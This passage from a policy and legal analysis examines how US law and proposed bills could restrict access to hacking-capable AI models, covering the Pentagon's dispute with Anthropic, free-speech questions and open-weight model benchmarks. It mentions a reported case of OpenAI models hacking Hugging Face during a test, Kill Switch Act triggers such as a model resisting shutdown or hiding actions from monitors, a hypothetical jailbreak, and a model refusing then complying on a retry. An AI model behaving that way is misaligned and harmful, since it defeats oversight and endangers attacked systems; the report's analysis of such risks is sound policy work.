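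The government could respond that the exception for informational materials doesn't cover a model's answers. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally don't extend the exception to material that didn't exist when the parties made their deal, and a model writes each answer on request. The exception also leaves out some information that export law already controls, which might include certain exploits. No court appears to have decided whether a model's answers are informational materials.

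### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure the military could get what it needed from industry. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president could therefore make an AI developer run the government's jobs first.

Using the act to keep a model from the public would be much harder. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A model isn't scarce the way steel can be, because serving one more customer doesn't use it up. The chips that run the model are scarce, so the government would have a better argument for claiming computing time than for cutting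 off the Toronto bank.

The administration has threatened to use the act to get more access for itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a 24 February meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke it. He wanted the company to supply its Claude models without two restrictions on military use.

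Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. The government could have replied, with fairly good reason, that the restrictions on the military's version were contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. No court had to decide the question because Hegseth chose another measure.

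The act also lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024, BIS used this power to propose requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations or owned very large computing clusters. Developers would have had to describe how they protected their weights and what their safety tests had found. The rule would have required some of the information that companies share voluntarily with CAISI, but it would not have let BIS stop a release. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule.

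A president could propose a similar rule without Biden's order, because the power comes from the act itself. But most of the act's powers, including this one, are temporary. In 2018 Congress renewed them until 30 September 2025, so any order that uses them after that date depends on a later extension. Hegseth's threat in February assumed that an extension was in force.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

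In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump used the emergency economic powers to sign Executive Order 13984, which deals with foreign hackers who rent American servers to disguise their attacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule under the order that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would also let Commerce bar or limit accounts held by particular foreigners or by people in particular countries. Another part of the proposal, which came from Biden's AI order, would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large models with hacking potential.

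The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. Someone who sends prompts to Claude is using Anthropic's software, so the definition probably doesn't cover an ordinary API. It might cover a service that gives each customer's agent a computer to run the customer's own code.

Even if the rule applied, it would only partly solve the problem of hidden users. In the earlier example, the German code-checking company would have to identify itself to the cloud provider that rents it a server in Virginia, but its Brazilian customer would not. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

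### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government has broad freedom to choose what it buys. It can also exclude a supplier that threatens the security of its systems. The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) used that power against Anthropic in 2026.

The department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At the February meeting, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. The dispute did not concern hacking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for Claude's military users already allowed offensive cyber operations.

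On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

The department gave its reasons mainly in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its restrictions amounted to a veto over operations. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim that it could disable or change Claude during an operation. The government argued instead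 that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Other officials didn't treat Anthropic as a saboteur. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun to use it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. That is why some reports say Anthropic won and others say it lost.

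| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Trial court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Set aside, with a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

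Anthropic's loss matters more to defence contractors than its win. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the second designation as an active requirement. The Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

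The two courts could read the two laws differently without contradicting each other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought Anthropic "manipulates" Claude simply by training it not to do certain tasks.

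Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described narrower threats.

The majority's reading could affect cyber safeguards. If motive is irrelevant, training a model to refuse hacking requests may also count as manipulating it. The Defense Department could then exclude a company for the kind of safeguard that the government wanted Anthropic to strengthen in June. The court didn't decide this question, but its reasoning seems to allow such an exclusion.

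Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an important military supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Hegseth's announcement included such a ban, and the government conceded in court that he had no statutory basis for it.

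On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

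### How exclusion puts pressure on a company

Excluding a company from government contracts doesn't stop it from serving the public. On the day of the designation, people and businesses in the US and abroad could use Claude as before. The June order, by contrast, took two models away from the public but left Anthropic free to sell its others.

But exclusion can cost a company far more than its own government sales. A contractor that can't use Claude on defence work may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep separate systems. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

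The government could use this pressure to limit access, for instance by telling a developer that it would buy only from companies that kept their best hacking models away from foreign customers. This condition wouldn't be an order, because the developer could refuse and lose the business, but it might be just as effective with a company that depended on federal contracts.

Anthropic's refusal shows that the pressure has limits. The company's reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit cited this as a reason to doubt that the designation had done much harm. Judge Lin gave the company's growth little weight because most of it came after her March injunction had suspended many of the measures. A smaller developer with fewer private customers would probably have found it harder to refuse.

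### Is running a model speech?

A developer challenging an access order would probably argue that the order restricts speech. The most useful precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 that the code was speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It struck down the licensing rules for encryption source code because they let officials block publication without adequate safeguards. Later that year, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, which means the opinion does not bind any court. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing.

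*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law, though it gives developers less protection. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government can regulate code because it makes computers do things, provided the government has a strong enough interest. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but thought the order targeted what the program did.

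All three cases were about publishing code, but a developer that offers a model through an API keeps the model itself private. The model's answers are the part of the service most likely to count as speech. If the Toronto engineer receives a paragraph about a flaw, she is reading information, as she would in a security manual. The exploit that comes with it is closer to the DVD program. If the model acts as an agent and breaks into a computer, the intrusion is conduct, and nobody could defend it as free speech.

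It is also unclear whose speech the answer is. Anthropic didn't write it or know what it would contain. The company could reply that it shaped the model's answers through training, and that the First Amendment protects readers as well as authors. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of the case. No appeals court appears to have decided whether running a model for customers is speech or conduct.

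Even if it is speech, the government may be able to restrict it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, although the advice was speech. The same reasoning would support an order against helping a named group of hackers, but it would give much weaker support to an order covering every foreigner, since most have no link to any such group. The Court has also said that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Toronto engineer couldn't bring the claim, but Anthropic or an American customer who lost access could.

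### Permission before speech

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after other publications printed similar information.

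A working exploit for an unpatched flaw is arguably more like the bomb article than the war history, because a reader could use it to do harm straight away. But the June order went beyond exploits and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners any answer from Fable or Mythos, even a harmless one.

If courts treated such an order as censorship, the procedures required by *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) might apply. The government would then have to decide quickly, go to court promptly, and prove that the restriction was justified. The Commerce Department did not go to court in June. Its best reply would be to cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a city didn't need those procedures for park permits that didn't depend on what people planned to say.

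An order that applies to two named models, regardless of what users ask them, looks a bit like a park permit requirement. But the government issued the order because of what the models might tell people, which makes it look more like censorship. Courts have not settled which comparison fits an AI model.

### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away certain rights. The two Anthropic rulings conflict on what due process required in March, although their readings of the two supply-chain laws do not actually conflict.

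Lin held that before designating Anthropic, the government should have told the company its concerns, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit found that a Chinese company should have had such a chance before the Pentagon labelled it a military company. Lin thought notice would have made a difference because Anthropic could easily have corrected the claim that it had a way into the military's models.

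The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's answer that it needed to act quickly and that Anthropic could object afterwards. The judges also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company made public statements about AI safety.

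The government could argue urgency more strongly for the June order than it could in March, because the public was already using Fable and Amazon had reported a jailbreak. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so Anthropic would have to show that it lost more than the ability to do so. Its best argument would concern the days after the shutdown, when officials had time to put their reasons in writing. No court has ruled on how much notice a developer should get before the government cuts off a model.

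### Who decides what a law means

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide the best reading themselves. That should help a developer when an agency stretches an old law to cover an API. For example, the Commerce Department could no longer win just by showing that its definition of "infrastructure as a service" was reasonable.

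The Supreme Court has also read the emergency economic powers act narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the act doesn't include imposing tariffs. A developer could argue that judges should be just as cautious about a claim that the act lets the president require licenses for AI models.

The government has several answers to a challenge based on *Loper Bright*. Congress sometimes expressly gives an agency discretion, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect that. Judges also still defer to officials' predictions about national security. And *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which doesn't apply to export controls. No court appears to have decided how far the ruling applies to an export-control order against an AI model.

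A court that interprets a law independently may also give the government more power than a developer expects. In September, the D.C. Circuit arrived at its own definition of "manipulate", which was broad enough to cover ordinary model training.

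## How would the proposed laws control access?

No federal statute clearly lets an agency cut off the American public's access to a hacking-capable model on the grounds that it is dangerous. Congress is considering several bills that would create this power or require developers to submit their models for review before release. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Department issue temporary emergency orders. Anthropic's draft bill would make Commerce ask a federal judge first. Press reports on the American AI Security Act and a law firm's summary of Anthropic's draft leave out some details, which the table marks as "not reported".

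| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those whose models fall under Commerce's rules | Those whose model cost over $100 million in computing and earned $500 million the year before | Those that trained a model with over 10^26 operations | The largest developers, judging by Anthropic's June framework |
| Trigger | Release or substantial modification | Serious incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk | Near-term catastrophic risk |
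| Who decides | NSA | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Time limit | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None on an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Not reported |
| If the agency does nothing | Developer may release the model | Order stays in force | Order lapses | Model stays available |
| Court review | Not reported | D.C. Circuit | Trial court in Washington, mainly for final orders | Before any halt |
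| Maximum penalty | Not reported | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Not reported |
| Can it restrict only some users? | Probably | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

### Review before release

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to each covered model and to share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

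If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to finish its review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a single extension, which would move the deadline to 30 April. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting any longer.

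Unlike the voluntary process under the June executive order, this default protects developers from an endless review. But it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the NSA had too few testers at the time.

The NSA could presumably recommend that a developer limit a model's hacking functions to vetted defenders. Release would generally depend on following the recommendations, so the review could restrict some users' access without delaying the model for everyone else.

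Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues that the government can't count on developers to volunteer. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He also says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has the clearances, but it has not shown that it could review every major release in 30 days. Some object to the NSA's role in the voluntary process because it works in secret and may want to keep useful flaws for itself. Those objections would be more serious if developers couldn't opt out.

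Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give the testing to NIST instead. His SAFE AI Act, part of a policy framework he released in July, would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm's summary doesn't specify the covered developers, a trigger, a deadline, a default, court review or a penalty, so it is unclear whether a model that failed NIST's test would be kept off the market or closed to certain users. Without some consequence for failure, NIST would have roughly the same role as now, able to measure models but not to hold them back.

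Warner's ban on bypass software would be a bigger change because it targets people who defeat safeguards rather than the developer whose safeguards fail. It could also apply to security researchers who write programs to search for jailbreaks, unless the final text exempts them.

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Rep. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The sponsors also cited the government's action against Anthropic on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

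The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to stop a model, end all access to it, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. Homeland Security could order any of these steps after one of four kinds of incident:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
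- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. If one customer's agent started attacking hospitals, Homeland Security could order the developer to suspend only that customer's account.

The bill gives developers weak protection against a mistaken order. After Homeland Security issued an order, the developer would have two days to ask for reconsideration. CISA's director would then have five days to answer, and if the director didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, but the model would stay off unless the court intervened. The order would have no expiry date. Homeland Security would have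 to report its reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the department to give the developer written reasons.

The revenue test would cover a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model throughout its first year. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could probably close this gap, because it would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

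Supporters such as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, say current law doesn't guarantee that a company can switch off its own model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic shut off two models worldwide within hours in June, so this argument is weaker for an ordinary API than for agents running inside customers' own systems.

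TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. A hospital that used one to sort patient messages, for example, could lose it without warning. The bill would require Homeland Security, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler steps such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

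The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

### Temporary orders from Commerce

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day the Kill Switch Act was introduced. An order under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require Commerce to find a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon (the bill includes cyber weapons but doesn't define them), by carrying out a cyberattack or serious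 crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

The emergency power would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commerce Department could later raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the bill would not cover some dangerous ones.

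Commerce could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, Commerce would have to explain the urgency in writing. Every order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction, and any fix that would remove the risk. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no such reasons.

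If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer could request a hearing until 11 March. Commerce would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. It would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. Without a decision, Commerce couldn't issue a final order, and the provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

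An order could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access. For example, Commerce could stop a developer from offering exploit-writing to the public but allow it for vetted defenders, or forbid API access only while a certain classifier was off. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would help against distillation by the developer or its partners, but it would do little about strangers who had already downloaded the weights, because the bill binds outsiders only if they know about the order and act together with the developer.

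The bill's main weakness is that courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. An 18-day order like the one in June could therefore end without ordinary court review, and the public might learn of it only when Commerce lifted it. But Congress would receive a copy within three days, and Anthropic would have known the reasons for the June order.

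The FRONTIER Act would also bar the president and every agency from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them for other reasons, such as a customer's suspected links to Chinese military intelligence. The government could therefore face fewer limits when it claimed a smaller danger, because the bill's deadlines and hearings wouldn't apply.

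Early warning would come partly from outside auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed auditor. The auditor would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

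The sponsors want one national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026). The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which would affect laws in California, New York and Illinois. This provision has also caused the most opposition. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House Democratic commission on AI declined in June to support the larger draft that the bill came from.

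Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she released a summary of a rewritten bill that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released the new bill text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders. Obernolte has not agreed to the rewrite, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

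### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold but gives the final decision to a court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

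The draft doesn't seem to be public, but it follows a framework Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, that framework would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, much as in the FRONTIER Act.

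Anthropic's preference for a legal process matches the safeguards Amodei asked for in June. It also serves the company's interest, because Commerce could not have shut off Fable by letter under this draft. It would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's jailbreak threatened a catastrophe, and by Anthropic's account the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

A law could require a judge's approval without making the government slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before the other side has had a chance to respond. Weighing the evidence would be harder. A judge with no technical background might have to decide overnight how dangerous a jailbreak was, when experts who had spent days on it disagreed. Independent testers could help, but only if they already had access to the model.

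### One jailbreak under the five proposals

Suppose researchers at a security company find on a Monday that a rephrased request gets past the safeguards of a popular public model, which writes working exploits for flaws in hospital software. The model's developer meets all the bills' size thresholds. Nobody has used the exploits in an attack, and the government learns of them that evening.

The American AI Security Act would be of little use if a model urgently needed a new safeguard after release, because the NSA's review would already be over. The Act might even delay the fix, since the developer might have to wait for another review if Commerce's rules treated the new safeguard as a substantial modification. The rules would need an exception for urgent fixes.

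Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would struggle to show that an incident had occurred, because the researchers found the problem in a test and it hasn't caused any damage. If a criminal used the same trick, the department could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill's wording may cover this, but its examples mostly concern a model that defies its developer's controls, not one that obeys a hostile customer. The department would have a stronger case after $100 million in damage, but by then many victims would already have been harmed.

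The Commerce Department could act on Monday night under the FRONTIER Act if it believed one attack on hospitals might seriously injure more than 50 people. It could then order the developer to block exploit requests from unvetted users until new safeguards passed a test. The threshold would be much harder to reach if the flaws were in shopping websites.

A developer might argue, as Anthropic did in June, that other models could write the same exploits. The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly settle whether this defence would work. It requires that a model's help with a weapon be "not publicly available", but its exception for public information doesn't cover information from other foundation models. The developer might therefore have a stronger defence if the exploit had already been published than if a rival's model could write it.

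Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would take much the same evidence to a judge, and the model would stay available until the judge ruled. Under Warner's proposal, NIST could presumably test the model again, but the published description gives it no power to pause access. His ban on bypass software might apply to someone who sold a program that automated the trick, but probably not to someone who typed the request by hand.

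If officials thought the jailbreak was serious but not catastrophic, none of the five proposals would clearly let them shut off the model. They would have to persuade the developer to act, or try export controls again.

### The European Union's power

The European Union already has a law that would let officials act on a less extreme risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, an amount the Kill Switch Act's highest fine would reach in 60 days.

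The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, which can include offensive cyber capability. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

In the hospital example, the failed safeguards might show that the developer had neglected these duties. The Commission could then ask for a repair or a withdrawal without having to predict 50 casualties. But the law sets no deadline for the whole process, and the Commission may first hold talks with the provider. The model would normally stay on the market until the Commission acted or the provider withdrew it voluntarily. The provider could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can also change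 the size of a fine.

The European Commission's power applies to models as products on the European market. It might ask a provider to offer a restricted version, but the law doesn't let it approve or reject individual customers. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't stop someone in the United States from using it to attack a hospital in Paris.

### Prospects in the new Congress

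Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. His chances improve in January, when he becomes chair of the Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

The FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That now looks unlikely because he and Trahan disagree over the rewrite. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. The American AI Security Act is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

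Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring list the ability to access secured systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. If meeting that criterion alone were enough, the bill might ban today's strongest hacking models, even for vetted defenders.

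Some kind of law has support in both parties. In September, ten House members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, urged House leaders to act immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and that Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

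Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 senators from outside their majority. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, up to four more than the Democrats will have.

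## Do access restrictions keep these capabilities from attackers?

The usual argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time before attackers get the same hacking capabilities. Hardly anyone claims that it can keep those capabilities from attackers for good. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes the White House's plan after Mythos appeared as a "cyber window of opportunity", in which American companies and agencies would use the best models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools.

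Access restrictions work only if attackers can't gain access to the restricted model or find an equally good one elsewhere. Even then, if attackers can already break into most of their targets with an older model, withholding the newest one won't protect those targets.

### Open-weight substitutes

An attacker who can't use Mythos can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far these models trail the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each, AISI looked for an older closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their release dates.

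AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or taking apart a compiled program to see how it works. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the eight hardest required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models repeatedly on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run.

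| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Estimated cost of a full network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that GLM-5.2, the better of the two, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

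The 4-month figure is better supported, because AISI has many short tasks and only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls in a network, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so an attacker who tuned one for hacking might do somewhat better.

The main caveat is that GLM-5.2 matched only closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

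Other estimates from British officials are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI said in June that open models might be five to seven months behind. Peter Haigh of the NCSC estimated four to six months in December. If Haigh is right, open-weight models now roughly match the frontier models of June to August, and so have passed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April. Anthropic's limits on that model would then have given defenders a head start of less than eight months.

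The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full network run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, which would pay for roughly 70 DeepSeek runs. Those runs wouldn't help much in a network that DeepSeek can't get through, but they could be useful to an attacker trying easy attacks on many organisations.

Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

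### How much of the lag a 30-day review uses

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. A full 30-day review is about 25% as long as the four-month lag and 14% as long as the seven-month lag.

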